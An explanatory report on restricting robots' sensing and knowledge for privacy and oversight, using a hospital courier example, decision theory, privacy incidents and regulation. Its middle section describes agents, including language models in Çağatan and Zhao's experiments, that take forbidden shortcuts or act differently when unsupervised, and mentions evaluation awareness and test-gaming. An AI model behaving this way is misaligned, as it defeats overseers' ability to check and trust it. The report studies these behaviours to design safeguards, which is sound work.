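# Restricting what a robot can sense and know: reasons, limits and effects on oversight

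## What a robot senses and knows, and where it can be restricted

A robot is a programmed machine that moves about or handles objects with some autonomy, meaning that it does its job based on what it senses and its own current condition, without a person steering it. This is close to the definition in ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), the international standard for robotics terms. Most robotics research tries to give robots better information, but the people who deploy a robot sometimes restrict what it can sense or know. They cover a camera, remove a positioning unit, blur images before the software receives them, or hide from the robot whether a run is a test. Their reasons include privacy, secrecy and the hope that a robot that knows less will be easier to control.

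A restriction is a deliberate limit on what a robot can sense, store, infer or learn from others, not on what it may do. The operator is the person or organisation that deploys the robot and is accountable for what it does. ISO's vocabulary uses "operator" more narrowly, for the person who starts, monitors and stops the machine. In this report, a robot knows something when its software holds the information in a form that can change what the robot does next. This definition doesn't depend on a theory of mind.

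### A hospital courier and its sensors

One example is a hospital courier robot, a wheeled cabinet about chest high that carries medicines and blood samples between the pharmacy, the laboratory and the wards. It has cameras, a laser scanner, encoders that count wheel turns, a positioning module, a fault monitor, a log, and a wireless link to the fleet software that assigns jobs. This example is invented but closely follows HOSBOT, which Dei, Gandah and colleagues tested in hospitals in Łódź, Madrid and Utrecht (*Design and Performance Evaluation of a Modular Mobile Robot*, 2026). Similar robots are in daily use. Toyota Memorial Hospital in Japan runs 24 couriers, which had covered 27,000 km by January 2026, according to Toyota's *Coexistence With the In-Hospital Transport Robot Potaro*.

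The cameras and the laser scanner face outward. The laser measures distances in one flat slice, so it can miss a tabletop while detecting the legs, and HOSBOT uses a depth camera to detect what the laser misses. What the robot knows also depends on how its software interprets the sensor signals. Toyota's earlier courier robots could not distinguish people from objects. They slowed and stopped for whatever was in the way, which worked in staff corridors but went badly among patients, who did not know how the robot would move. Toyota then developed person recognition that combines a laser scanner with a fisheye camera.

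Body sensors measure the robot itself. The courier has wheel encoders, an inertial unit that registers acceleration and turning, and a battery gauge. It can use the encoders and inertial unit for dead reckoning, which means estimating its position by adding up its movements from a known start. Small errors also add up, so the estimate drifts after a few corridors.

A robot corrects the drift through localisation, working out where it is by comparing its outward sensors' readings with a map. HOSBOT's method tracks many candidate positions at once and favours those that best match the laser's readings of the walls. Dei and colleagues report accuracy within a few centimetres. Their hospitals also had wall antennas that located radio tags to the nearest room, and the courier's positioning module works in the same way. The courier can therefore find its position using its wheels, laser or radio,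 and the building has its own way of locating the courier.

### One reading, from camera to fleet server

Suppose the courier comes to a ward door and needs to know whether the door is open. No sensor delivers that fact. The camera delivers an image, recognition software turns the image into a reading, "open" or "closed", and the reading is sometimes wrong. What the robot ends up with is a state estimate: its current best guess, with its uncertainty, about itself and its surroundings. Thrun (2005), in *Probabilistic robotics*, calls this the robot's belief and gives the rule for updating it:

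new belief(x) = η · p(z | x) · old belief(x)

Here x is a possible state of the door, z is the reading, p(z | x) is the probability of getting that reading if the door is in that state, and η scales the results to add up to 1. In Thrun's example, the robot starts with a belief of 0.5 that the door is open. Its camera reads "open" 60% of the time when the door is open and 20% of the time when it is closed. One "open" reading therefore gives 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 for open and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 for closed. After scaling, the belief that the door is open is 0.75.

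A robot's actions also inform its beliefs. Thrun's robot pushes the door, and a push opens a closed door eight times in ten. The courier can send a radio command to the door opener with the same chance of success. The belief that the door is open rises to 0.95, and a second "open" reading raises it to 0.983. A courier without a camera that starts at 0.5 and sends the command reaches a belief of 0.9, because it has a record of its own command and a model of what the command usually does. Cutting off a sensor may therefore leave the robot with other sources for the same belief.

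The state estimate then goes to the policy, the program or trained network that turns a robot's inputs into actions, such as driving on, waiting or taking another route. In HOSBOT, the position estimate, the map and the route planner are separate pieces of software, so an engineer can identify where each item of information passes from one to the next. Some newer robots use a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Such a model may have no separate variable for "door open" that anyone could withhold.

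Information passes from the policy into the log. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) drafts a standard for a robot's equivalent of a flight recorder. The recorder stores sensor data, the commands to the motors, the positions the motors actually reached, and the robot's decisions, ideally with reasons, all with date and time. Camera frames and decision codes are optional fields. Data flow only from the robot to the log, so that recording cannot affect the robot's operation. The operator therefore holds a record of the robot that the robot cannot read. Winfield and colleagues concede in a footnote that a robot that consulted its log to answer "Why did you just do that?" would break the one-way rule.

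The last stage is telemetry, the data that a robot sends to its operator or maker while it works. VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026), a voluntary recommendation from the German car industry's association, sets out a common format under which each robot localises itself and continuously transmits its status. A message definition from TU Dresden, in the style of an older version of that format, has fields for battery, errors, safety state and operating mode, and an optional field for position. By the time the fleet software shows "waiting at door", traces of the original image may exist in the camera's buffer, the state estimate, the log and an on-site server. Restricting the data in one of these places does not restrict it in the others.

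### Three kinds of self-knowledge

Self-knowledge is a robot's information about itself, and it comes in three kinds that an operator can restrict separately.

The most ordinary kind of knowledge is a robot's knowledge of its own body and faults. Thrun includes battery charge and whether a sensor is broken among the things a robot may need to estimate, just as it estimates the state of a door. The courier's fault monitor compares the wheel speed the policy commanded with the speed the encoders measured, and a lasting gap suggests a slipping wheel or a failing motor.

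Knowledge of the deployment situation covers which site the robot is in, what kind of work it is doing there, and whether the work is real. In the Łódź pilot, HOSBOT drove about 40 metres through a patient-free part of a working emergency department, with empty vials in place of blood samples. A route planner like HOSBOT's does not need to distinguish this test from a real delivery. A policy built on a large general-purpose model might detect the difference from the empty corridor or the wording of its instructions. Evaluation awareness is an AI system's recognition that it is being tested.

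A robot's self-knowledge can also include the controls that others hold over it, such as an off switch, a remote stop or a staff member's ability to cancel a job. HOSBOT has emergency buttons on its base and cart, and a stop command in the staff's web interface that overrides everything else. When somebody presses a button, the robot's lights turn a steady red, so its electronics register the press. Registering a press is much less than knowing beforehand that the button exists, who can reach it and what would make them press it. Only a policy that can represent such things and plan around them has this kind of self-knowledge, so withholding it makes a difference only for such a policy.

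### Seven places to cut

*Protecting User Data Through Privacy-Sensitive Robot Design* (Sullivan and Mutlu, 2025) sorts privacy threats into data collection, retention and exposure. An operator who also cares about what information the policy has needs finer categories.

| Cut | On the courier | Who loses the information | Can someone reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the part out | No camera on the cabinet | Robot, operator, and any intruder in the robot's software | Only by fitting hardware |
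| Power the part off | A switch cuts the camera's supply | The same parties, while the power is off | Yes, whoever controls the switch |
| Withhold the signal from the policy | The camera runs but the planner gets no images | The policy; the log and the operator may keep it | Yes, by a software change |
| Coarsen the signal | Room number in place of coordinates | Everyone who gets only the coarse version, in part | For new data, yes; lost detail stays lost unless a raw copy exists |
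| Keep data on the robot | No video over the wireless link | Operator and maker; the robot loses nothing | Yes, and stored data can still go out later |
| Erase memory | Delete yesterday's images | Robot, and operator if no copy exists | Only from a copy |
| Remove knowledge from a trained network | Retrain the policy until it no longer recognises faces | The policy | Yes, by reloading the old network or training again |

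Leaving out a sensor seems the most final way to restrict what a robot itself can collect, but there may still be sensors in the room around it. *Perception Is All You Need* (2026), which presents a cardboard character with painted eyes and no sensors, argues that only a robot without a visual sensor is physically incapable of collecting visual data. The factory robots in *Infrastructure-based Autonomous Mobile Robots for Internal Logistics* (2025) carry no cameras or laser scanners, but fifteen ceiling cameras cover the whole area where they drive and locate each one by a printed marker.

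When a part is only switched off or covered, much depends on who can turn it back on or uncover it. The bedside robot in *Ask Before It Tells* (2026) has a "look away" state in which the head turns to the wall and the lens retracts. A person starts it by showing a palm, and a timeout ends it. This physically blocks the camera's view, but the robot's own controller restores it. The designers want people to see at a glance whether the robot is watching, but have not yet tested whether they can.

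Designers can remove detail before a sensor captures it or afterwards. *Privacy-Preserving Pose Estimation for Human-Robot Interaction* (Xia, Tang and colleagues, 2020) builds on the idea of putting a translucent cover over the lens so that the robot sees only people's shadows. *Real-Time Privacy Preservation for Robot Visual Perception* (2025) describes a system that conceals sensitive objects in the camera stream after capture, while the robot navigates.

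How much a robot can do with a coarse signal depends on the task. Zhang and Shell (2020), in *Abstractions for computing all robotic sensors*, model a sensor as a map from each event in the world to the set of readings the robot might receive. If two events can produce the same reading, the robot cannot tell from that reading which one occurred. In one of their examples, a robot that must avoid a stairwell starts in one of three places and needs to reach a charger. With a simple distance sensor, it reaches one without ever finding out whether it started in place 1 or place 3.

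Erasure is often routine. Recorders have limited storage and overwrite their oldest entries. According to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), a flight recorder typically holds 17 to 25 hours of data, and a car's recorder may hold as little as 30 seconds. Removing knowledge from a trained network is harder to confirm, because the knowledge is spread across millions or billions of numerical weights and there is no file to delete. Engineers train the network further until tests no longer detect the knowledge, but the network may still contain it.

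### Limits on action, disclosure and truth

Three other measures resemble restrictions and often accompany them.

A limit on action restricts what a robot may do without changing the information it has. The usual example is a geofence, a boundary on a map that the robot is programmed not to cross. In HOSBOT, staff marked forbidden zones by hand on the planner's map, so the robot has the boundary in its memory. VDA instead recommends that the fleet software keep the full network of routes and the rules on which robot may use which stretch, and send each robot only the stretches open to it, without the rules. Both methods keep the robot out of the operating theatre, but only HOSBOT's robot has a record that the theatre is off limits.

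The two sorts of limit can also overlap. *Robots as AI Double Agents* (2023) simulates a robot that plans its movements so that its camera sees less of the space around people's heads. This restricts the robot's motion in order to limit what it knows. To plan this way, the robot needs to know roughly where people will be, so it still needs some information about them.

A limit on disclosure controls what the robot passes on. In the fifth row of the table, for example, the robot keeps all its information, but people outside don't receive it. Over time, such a limit can also restrict what the robot knows. According to The Robot Report's *Five years of operation shape Diligent Robotics rollout of Moxi 2.0* (2026), Diligent Robotics runs all safety and autonomy functions on board its hospital robot Moxi, so the robot can finish its tasks without Wi-Fi, and uses the fleet's experience for training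 in the cloud. If a hospital blocked the upload, the current robot would lose nothing, but its next software version would have less information about that hospital.

Withholding information leaves a robot uncertain and able to register that it is uncertain, whereas false information makes its state estimate confident and wrong. If the ward door in the earlier example is closed, a courier robot with no image still puts the probability that it is open at 0.5, and a sensible policy treats that as a reason for care. A false "open" reading raises the estimate to 0.75, and three in a row, treated as independent, raise it to 0.96. The false readings also go into the log.

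Careless engineering can turn withholding a sensor reading into supplying a false one. Software that expects a number from a disconnected sensor still has to receive some value, and if a laser scanner's value is set to zero, it appears to indicate a wall against the bumper. An operator who wants to withhold a reading should check that the policy receives an explicit "no reading" and has a rule for that case.

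### Two hard cases

A courier robot may keep its camera on while its software discards the images. How much this restricts the robot depends on when the software discards them. If the camera's driver drops each image on arrival, the policy receives no images, and the case belongs with withheld signals. If the software first uses the image to find obstacles and then deletes it, only storage is restricted. The robot has already sensed and responded to a patient in the corridor, and its state estimate may still contain "person, two metres ahead" after the image is gone. In both cases the camera captures a full picture, and the patient sees the same lens. Xia and colleagues raise the same objection to blurring, because methods that process video already taken still let the robot capture it in high fidelity. An intruder or a later software update could keep the images that the present software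 discards.

A courier that knows its position but is not allowed to report it can still localise and make its deliveries. Its policy has lost nothing, so by the definition above the operator is restricted, not the robot. The message format from TU Dresden would permit this, since a robot can leave out the position field and still send a valid status. Staff would then see that the courier had a healthy battery and no errors, but not where in the hospital it was. They can still find it if the antennas on the walls pick up its tag, but if someone has disabled those as well, only the courier will have its position.

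## When it helps an operator for the robot to know less

Decision theory contains a general argument against restricting what a robot knows. In *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967), the statistician I. J. Good proved that a rational decision-maker never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before choosing. "Rational" here means that the decision-maker updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, as the courier did at the ward door, and then takes the action with the highest expected payoff. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the argument to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

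### Why free information cannot hurt a rational robot

Suppose the courier earns 10 points for choosing the ward door if it is open and loses 10 if it is closed, while a detour always earns 2. If its belief that the door is open is 0.5, choosing the door earns 0 on average, so it takes the detour for 2 points. Now suppose it first looks with the same unreliable camera as before. On 40% of trips the camera reads "open" and the courier's belief rises to 0.75. Choosing the door then earns 5 points on average, so the courier goes that way. On the other 60% its belief falls to one third and it takes the detour. With the camera, the courier earns an average of 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 2 = 3.2 points, 1.2 more than without it.

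Good's proof compares the same two quantities in general:

choosing now = max over actions of [ sum over readings of P(reading) × payoff(action, given reading) ]

looking first = sum over readings of P(reading) × max over actions of [ payoff(action, given reading) ]

Schwarz points out in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* that choosing now means taking the action with the highest average payoff, while looking first means taking the best action for each reading. The average payoff from looking first can never be lower, because a robot that has looked can still ignore the reading and do what it would have done anyway. Looking first raises the average payoff unless one action is best after every possible reading.

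The statistician David Blackwell extended the comparison from one decision to all decisions. His *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) calls one signal more informative than another if every result attainable with the weaker signal is also attainable with the stronger one, whatever the available actions and losses. A related condition is that adding noise to the stronger signal could produce the weaker one. For example, a courier with a perfect door sensor could imitate the camera by randomly reporting "open" 60% of the time when the door is open and 20% of the time when it is closed. Blackwell proved that the two conditions are equivalent when the world has two possible states. His *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) credits Sherman and Stein with proving the case of finitely many outcomes and extends the result beyond that case.

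Coarsening a courier's exact coordinates to a room number can't help a rational decision-maker do better on any task, because anyone who has the coordinates can work out the room number. Many pairs of sensors can't be ranked this way. For example, neither a thermometer nor a laser scanner can replace the other, and which is more useful depends on the job.

### Four premises and their exceptions

Good's theorem counts against a restriction only if four premises hold: the robot uses the information well, the information is free, the robot's goals are the operator's goals, and nobody else reacts to what the robot knows or steals it. The proof already assumes some of this. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms makes explicit that observing must not change anything relevant, and that the decision-maker must update correctly and then choose the best action. But the payoff in the proof is the robot's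 own, so the result applies to the operator only if the robot and the operator have the same goals. There is a sound reason for a restriction only when at least one of the four premises is false.

Extra information can make a robot perform worse if its policy uses that information badly. Skyrms gives the extreme case of a compulsive loser who updates correctly and then picks the worst option. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) shows that complete information can also hurt decision-makers who usually choose the better option but make more mistakes when the options are close in value. For example, a courier robot might pick the better of two routes with probability 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is the difference in points. The corridor beats the lift by 10 points on quiet days and by 1 on busy days, and half the days are quiet.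 Without a crowd sensor, the courier acts on the average difference of 5.5, takes the corridor 99.6% of the time, and averages 5.48 points more than it would by always using the lift. With the sensor, it takes the corridor almost always on quiet days but only 73% of the time on busy ones, and the average gain falls to 5.37. The corridor is better on both kinds of day, so the sensor gives the courier no good reason to switch routes and leads to more mistakes overall. Retraining the policy would be a better fix than removing the sensor, if the operator can do it.

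Gathering information also uses resources, and Good's condition, which Torsell quotes, is that the cost be negligible. The door reading is worth 1.2 points, so a look isn't worth taking if it uses time or battery worth more than that. Observation can even use up the thing observed. Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, lights it to check. A rational robot would decline a look that isn't worth taking, so the operator has to step in only for costs that the robot's payoff leaves out, such as the price of the camera.

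Leaks are one way that a robot's knowledge can harm its operator. *Complete characterization of a class of privacy-preserving tracking problems* (Zhang and Shell, 2018) gives the example of a home robot that learns a family's routine in order to vacuum at convenient times, and so holds information that others could profit from. The paper then turns to a robot that must follow a panda without leading poachers to it. The information is still useful to the robot, but if the door camera gains 1.2 points a trip and a leaked image of a patient loses the operator 1,000 points, one leak every 800 trips is enough to cancel the gain.

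Other people may also react to the fact that a robot looks. In one of Schwarz's examples, a reliable predictor puts $1 in a black box if she expects you to check the weather and $2 in a white box if she doesn't. You think each prediction equally likely. If you don't look, you take the white box and expect $1. If you do look, you conclude that she foresaw it and take the black box, which beforehand was worth only 50 cents. (This assumes that you judge actions only by what they cause.)

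A robot that can tell when it is being tested may game the test. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) cites the diesel cars that behaved differently when they detected that their emissions were being measured, which made regulators' measurements misleading. In such a case, giving the machine more information leaves the people checking it with less. Gaming a test usually also involves a mismatch of goals, since a machine that shared the regulators' goals would have had no reason to behave differently.

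### The forbidden shortcut

When two parties share a goal, withholding information is hard to justify. Emmons and colleagues prove that a person and an AI assistant with the same reward always have a best joint plan in which the assistant's policy, taken as a whole, does not interfere with what the person observes. This guarantee does not hold when their interests compete. The paper cites a 1990 result that giving all players common knowledge can leave them all worse off.

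Suppose the courier can save time by cutting through a corridor that the operator has forbidden. The robot gains 5 points for taking the shortcut if no supervisor is present and loses 10 otherwise. The supervisor is absent on 30% of trips. Without a sensor for the supervisor, the robot expects 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 10 = −5.5 points from the shortcut and never takes it. With the sensor, it takes the shortcut only when the supervisor is absent and gains an average of 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 points a trip. The corridor houses patients in isolation, so the operator loses 20 points each time the robot uses it, or 6 a trip on average. The sensor raises the robot's expected payoff, consistent with Good's theorem, but lowers the operator's.

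The restriction works only if the supervisor is absent on fewer than two thirds of trips. At two thirds, the courier does equally well whether or not it cuts through. If the supervisor is absent more often than that, a courier without the sensor cuts through every time, and the operator would have been better off leaving the sensor in.

| Supervisor absent | Robot's gain per trip, no sensor | Operator's loss, no sensor | Robot's gain per trip, with sensor | Operator's loss, with sensor |
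|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of trips | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 6 |
| 60% | 0 | 0 | 3 | 12 |
| 70% | 0.5 | 20 | 3.5 | 14 |
| 90% | 3.5 | 20 | 4.5 | 18 |

A heavier penalty reduces the share of trips that need a supervisor. If the courier loses 100 points when caught, supervising 5% of trips is enough to deter it, provided it can't tell which trips are supervised. Leike and colleagues suggest random inspections on the same principle.

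A second cue can undo the restriction. Suppose the corridor lights are off on 80% of trips when no supervisor is there, and off on 10% of trips when one is. When the courier finds the lights off, its belief that no supervisor is there rises to 77%, which is over the threshold, so it cuts through. This happens on 31% of trips, and the operator loses 6.2 a trip, slightly more than with the dedicated sensor.

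Leike and colleagues built a simulated world with this structure on a small grid. A supervisor is present in half the runs, and the agent can see whether the supervisor is there. The agent loses 30 points for crossing a marked tile on the short path, but only if the supervisor is present. A hidden score subtracts the 30 points whether or not the supervisor is there. Two standard learning algorithms, trained for a million steps, both learned to take the short path when the supervisor was absent.

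Results from newer systems are more mixed. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave language models a text version of the same world without explaining the rewards. The models took the short path whether or not the supervisor was present. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 points of visible reward and 13.4 on the hidden score. A model that always takes the short path would be expected to show a gap of about 15, since it escapes a 30-point penalty half the time. Hiding the supervisor from such a model would not change its behavior.

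Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models on the visible reward. The largest, with 14 billion parameters, scored roughly 40 visible points and 25 hidden ones. Under the original payoffs, reaching the goal earns 50 points, but a model that always crossed the tile would lose 15 on average and could not exceed 35. The trained model must therefore have mostly avoided the tile under supervision and crossed it otherwise. If so, it had learned to act on whether it was being supervised, which is the information an operator would want to hide.

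### Finding which facts a robot would use

Engineers can work out the shortcut by hand. For larger systems, they can draw a causal influence diagram, a graph of causes and effects around a decision. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) use three kinds of node: decisions, utilities (what the agent tries to maximise) and everything else. Arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. An arrow into a decision is an information link, meaning that when the agent decides, it knows the value of the node where the arrow starts.

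For the courier, arrows run from "supervisor" to "robot's reward" and "corridor lights", and from "route" to "robot's reward". To test whether the robot could gain from observing a fact, the engineer draws an information link from the fact to the decision. The engineer then treats the decision and the robot's other observations as known, and looks for an open path from the fact to a utility that the decision affects. A known node closes a path if it is a link in a chain of arrows or a common cause of the nodes on either side. Where two arrows on a path point into the same node, the path is closed unless that node or one of its effects is known. If every path is closed, a condition called d-separation, the robot cannot gain from observing the fact.

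The supervisor passes the test because an arrow leads directly from it to the reward. The lights fail while the courier has its supervisor sensor, because their only path to the reward runs through something the courier already knows. If the sensor is removed, that path opens and the lights become worth observing. An engineer can therefore use the diagram to see which cue to worry about next.

Everitt and colleagues find the same pattern in a university's program for predicting applicants' grades. In their diagram, race influences which high school an applicant attended, and the school influences the grade. When the school is an input, adding race would not improve the predictions, but they still respond to race through the school. The proposed fix is to remove the school from the inputs. The predictions then stop responding to race, but adding race would now improve them, so the program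 would use it if it had access.

The operator can run the test again, using the operator's own loss as the utility. In the shortcut example, only the route affects that loss, so the supervisor's presence fails the test and hiding it does the operator no harm. If the supervisor might step in front of the courier, their presence could affect the operator's loss through a collision, and the restriction would have a drawback.

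A negative result holds for any set of numbers, but a positive result means only that the fact would be useful for some set of numbers. For example, a courier that earned 5 points for cutting through when unsupervised and 2 when supervised would always cut through, so it would have no use for the sensor, even though its diagram is the same. Everitt and colleagues add that the diagrams can't show how strong an incentive is, that the causal relations have to be known, and that relations that change over time are hard to draw. Their theorem covers a single decision, and they credit Lee and Bareinboim (2020) with a criterion for several.

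### Correcting the goals instead

One objection is that the courier's sensor does harm only because its reward is wrong. If the robot lost 20 points for taking the shortcut whether or not anyone was watching, it would stay out of the corridor with or without the sensor, and more information could only help. Leike and colleagues suggest learning the reward from people, so that the robot's model of the supervisor's wishes still applies when the supervisor has left. *Parenting* (2019) reports a small success with this approach. An agent learned from human feedback in a supervised grid, and nothing in its training marked the supervisor's departure as significant. With the supervisor gone, its policy remained optimal in 96 of 100 trials, and in the other four the agent ran into a wall.

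Nobody can fully verify a robot's goals. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that a suite of tests can reveal a problem but can't prove that there is none. Çağatan and Zhao's results support this. In a boat-racing task, explicitly telling one model to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9 to 22, still far below the 48 that another model reached without being told. In a task about accepting interruption, a model got a hidden score of 41, around the maximum, because it mistook the interruption tile for something to collect. An operator who saw only that score would have concluded that the model had the right goals.

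I think the reply justifies using a restriction alongside better goals, but not in place of them.

The corridor lights show that the restriction needs checking too. It also hides evidence about the courier's goals. A courier that stays out of the corridor because it can't detect the supervisor leaves the same record as one that has the right goals. To tell them apart, the operator can restore the sensor in a simulator and watch what the courier does when the corridor is empty, but this works only if the courier can't distinguish the simulator from the hospital.

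## Restricting cameras and other sensors to protect people and secrets

Hiding a supervisor from a robot makes sense only if the robot might misuse what it knows. Cameras and microphones create a problem even when the robot's goals are exactly right, because other people can get hold of the recordings. A thief can break into the robot or the server that stores them. A court can order a hospital to hand over video that a courier robot recorded in its corridors. The robot's maker may receive recordings routinely, under a contract that the people recorded never signed.

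*The Robot Is Not the Problem* (2026), a policy paper from Aii, distinguishes the data that a contract covers, such as inspection records or inventory counts, from the "operations record" of what the robot perceived while it worked. That record includes maps, sightings of people, routes, sounds, and the Bluetooth and Wi-Fi signatures of nearby devices. According to Aii, robot makers want to pool these records to train the next model. A courier robot's contract might mention only delivery times, while its operations record could show whose phone was in which corridor and at what time. Covering the camera would not prevent this, because the robot detects phones by radio.

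Leaving out a sensor protects against thieves, courts and the robot's maker, because none of them can obtain data the robot never collected. If the robot does record, passwords, encryption and contracts have to keep working for as long as the recordings exist.

### A flaw in a household robot

In early 2026 the software engineer Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer his new robot vacuum, a DJI Romo, with a game controller. *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers, and extracted the digital token that proved he owned it. The servers accepted the same token for nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries, so he could watch live camera feeds, switch on microphones and compile floor plans of strangers' homes. He reported the flaw and did not exploit it.

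DJI writes in *Security and Continuous Improvement* that its staff found the problem in a routine review in late January, and that two independent researchers then reported it too. DJI calls it a "backend validation issue", meaning the fault was in the servers, not the vacuums. Encrypting the link between vacuum and server would not have helped, because the server treated a stranger as the owner. A vacuum without a microphone would have had no sound to leak, even with the same server fault.

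DJI has since offered customers ways to limit what its robot vacuums record and share. According to Engadget's *DJI launches new robot vacuums with an eye toward data privacy* (2026), the Romo 2 will get a Local Data Mode in the last quarter of 2026. It cuts the phone app's internet connection so that the vacuum's photos and videos don't reach outside servers. Users can also disable the cameras and microphone, though an intruder could switch them back on unless the setting cuts their power.

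*Cybersecurity AI* (2025), a security study of the Unitree G1 humanoid robot, reports that the G1's depth cameras, two microphones and satellite positioning receiver all publish their readings on the local network. Even if an owner blocks the robot's internet access, these data can still leak to others on the same Wi-Fi, so the owner would also need to consider who has access to it.

### The US ban on new foreign-made robots

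On July 28, 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added foreign-made "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List, which contains equipment that national security agencies consider an unacceptable risk. The FCC has to authorise most electronic devices before anyone may sell them in the country, and it has to follow the agencies' determinations about the list. According to the FCC's public notice (2026), the agencies wrote that advanced robots "collect data that could be leveraged by malign actors to surveil Americans". They said such actors could also use the data to help foreign intelligence services or to take control of the robots remotely. Their other main reason was economic, as they did not want the country to depend on foreign suppliers.

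The Decoder's *FCC bans new Chinese robots and power inverters* (2026) adds that the agencies were worried about laser, optical, acoustic and thermal sensors, which can build detailed maps of a robot's surroundings. The agencies also cited three incidents, listed in *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) by the law firm K&L Gates. One, which closely matches the Romo case, was a flaw that exposed camera feeds, sound and maps from thousands of household robots. Another, from September 2025, let an attacker take over a robot and scan for others nearby. The third was an apparent backdoor in robot dogs that gave remote access to their cameras and controls.

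The ban covers machines that move on the ground, work at a distance from their human operator and weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg) with their docking station. To be covered, a machine must also have a sensor that perceives its surroundings, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second, and software for functions such as navigation or data collection. Humanoids, robot dogs and most robot vacuums and lawn mowers meet this definition. It excludes drones, cars, fixed industrial arms and medical devices regulated by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). According to Crowell & Moring's *FCC Clarifies Covered List for Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026), the FCC added in August that guided vehicles on fixed paths may also count. A new foreign-made hospital courier robot would therefore probably need an exemption, unless the FDA regulated it as a medical device.

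According to an FCC fact sheet (2026), the ban prevents new models from getting the authorisation they need for import, marketing or sale. Shops can still sell models that the FCC has already approved, people can keep using robots they own, and the ban doesn't affect purchases by federal agencies. The Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, can exempt a robot or a class of robots.

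The agencies justify the ban partly by what robots sense and send, but whether it covers a robot depends on where the robot is made. According to Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), a robot is domestic if it is manufactured in the United States and American parts make up more than 65% of the cost of its components, rising to 75% in 2029. The ban would not cover an American robot with the same cameras, microphone and badly protected server as the Romo. The Decoder reports The Verge's criticism that the exemption process includes no security questions. Applicants must disclose where they design and build the robot and commit to producing it in America.

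One argument for considering origin is that a government can put pressure on a company in its own territory. The agencies pointed out that some countries forbid companies to tell customers about security flaws. However, the ban applies to every foreign country, including allies, so this argument supports only part of the ban.

The definition requires both a sensor and a fast connection, so a foreign maker could avoid the ban by limiting either one. A vacuum that navigates by bumping into furniture and has no network connection would fall outside the ban and have very little data to leak. But a maker could instead slow the connection to just under 200 kilobits per second. At that speed a robot can still send about 2 gigabytes a day, enough for a floor plan and thousands of photographs.

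The rules also affect attempts to make existing robots safer. Sidley notes that without a waiver, a robot on the list could not have received even a security patch. The FCC issued a waiver on the same day, allowing protective software updates until at least January 1, 2029. The waiver doesn't cover hardware changes, so a maker who wanted to add a camera shutter to an approved model might need an exemption first.

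### The panda and the poachers

Some robots can't do without the sensor, because their job is to watch something. The roboticist Jason O'Kane described an extreme case in 2008, which Zhang and Shell quote and analyse. A robot follows a giant panda through a nature reserve, takes partial readings of its position, and radios them to a base station. Poachers eavesdrop on the radio or break into the robot. As a worst case, O'Kane assumes that they can read everything the robot collects, although they can't steer it. The base station needs the panda's rough location, but the poachers must not learn its precise location. Since both may see the same data, the robot itself must know only roughly where the panda is.

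Detail is safe from the poachers only if the sensor never captures it. Zhang and Shell reject taking precise readings and then blurring or deleting them, because the poachers may have tampered with the software that does this, and it may be saving a copy of every reading elsewhere.

O'Kane therefore gave his robot a crude sensor. Using four infrared detectors, the robot can sense only which quadrant around it contains the panda. The area where the panda could be, given all the readings so far, must fit inside a large disk so that the base station can keep track of the animal. It must also be big enough to contain a smaller disk, so that the poachers don't learn too much about where the panda is.

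A crude sensor alone is not enough to protect a secret, because the robot can combine its readings. Suppose the robot knows that a panda is asleep somewhere along a one-kilometre path, and its sensor reports only "left of me" or "right of me". If the robot takes each reading from the middle of the stretch where the panda could still be, each reading halves that stretch, and ten readings narrow it to about a metre. A moving panda is harder to locate, because old readings become out of date.

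Zhang and Shell analyse this for a panda on a line. L is the length of the stretch where the panda could be. In each time step the panda can move up to δ/2 in either direction, so L grows by δ. The robot then takes a reading that splits the stretch into i equal parts and shows which part contains the panda:

new L = (L + δ) / i

After every reading, L must be at least r_p, the privacy limit, and at most r_t, the tracking limit. With a one-bit sensor, i is 2 if the robot stands in the middle of the stretch, and 1 if it stands beyond the end, where the reading is known in advance. Zhang and Shell prove that a designer need only consider equal parts. If the parts are unequal, the panda might be in the smallest, which is worse for privacy than an equal share, or in the largest, which is worse for tracking.

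Suppose δ = 2, r_p = 2, r_t = 5 and L starts at 3. If the robot splits the stretch in half every time, L becomes (3 + 2)/2 = 2.5, then 2.25, then 2.125, and so on. L gets ever closer to 2 without falling below it, so the robot can go on forever. This works because halving L + δ gives the average of L and δ, and if both are within the limits, so is their average.

With δ = 2, r_p = 3 and r_t = 4, no strategy works, even though a stretch of 3.5 would satisfy both limits. From 3.5, splitting gives 2.75, which would let the poachers know too much, and not splitting gives 5.5, which is too wide to keep track of the panda. The best starting point is 4, where splitting gives exactly 3. On the next step the robot can get only 2.5 or 5, and both break a limit.

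A better sensor that split the stretch into three parts would not help this robot, because L would then be 2 or less, which is even worse for privacy. More generally, Zhang and Shell show that as a sensor gets finer, the robot's ability to track while preserving privacy approaches a bound.

A faster panda would help, though. If δ were 3.5, between the two limits, splitting the stretch in half would work forever. Taking readings less often has the same effect, because the panda can go further between them, but it leaves the base station with a longer stretch just before each reading. The designer could also relax the tracking limit from 4 to 6. With δ = 2, the robot would then take an uninformative reading whenever L was 4 or less and split the stretch otherwise.

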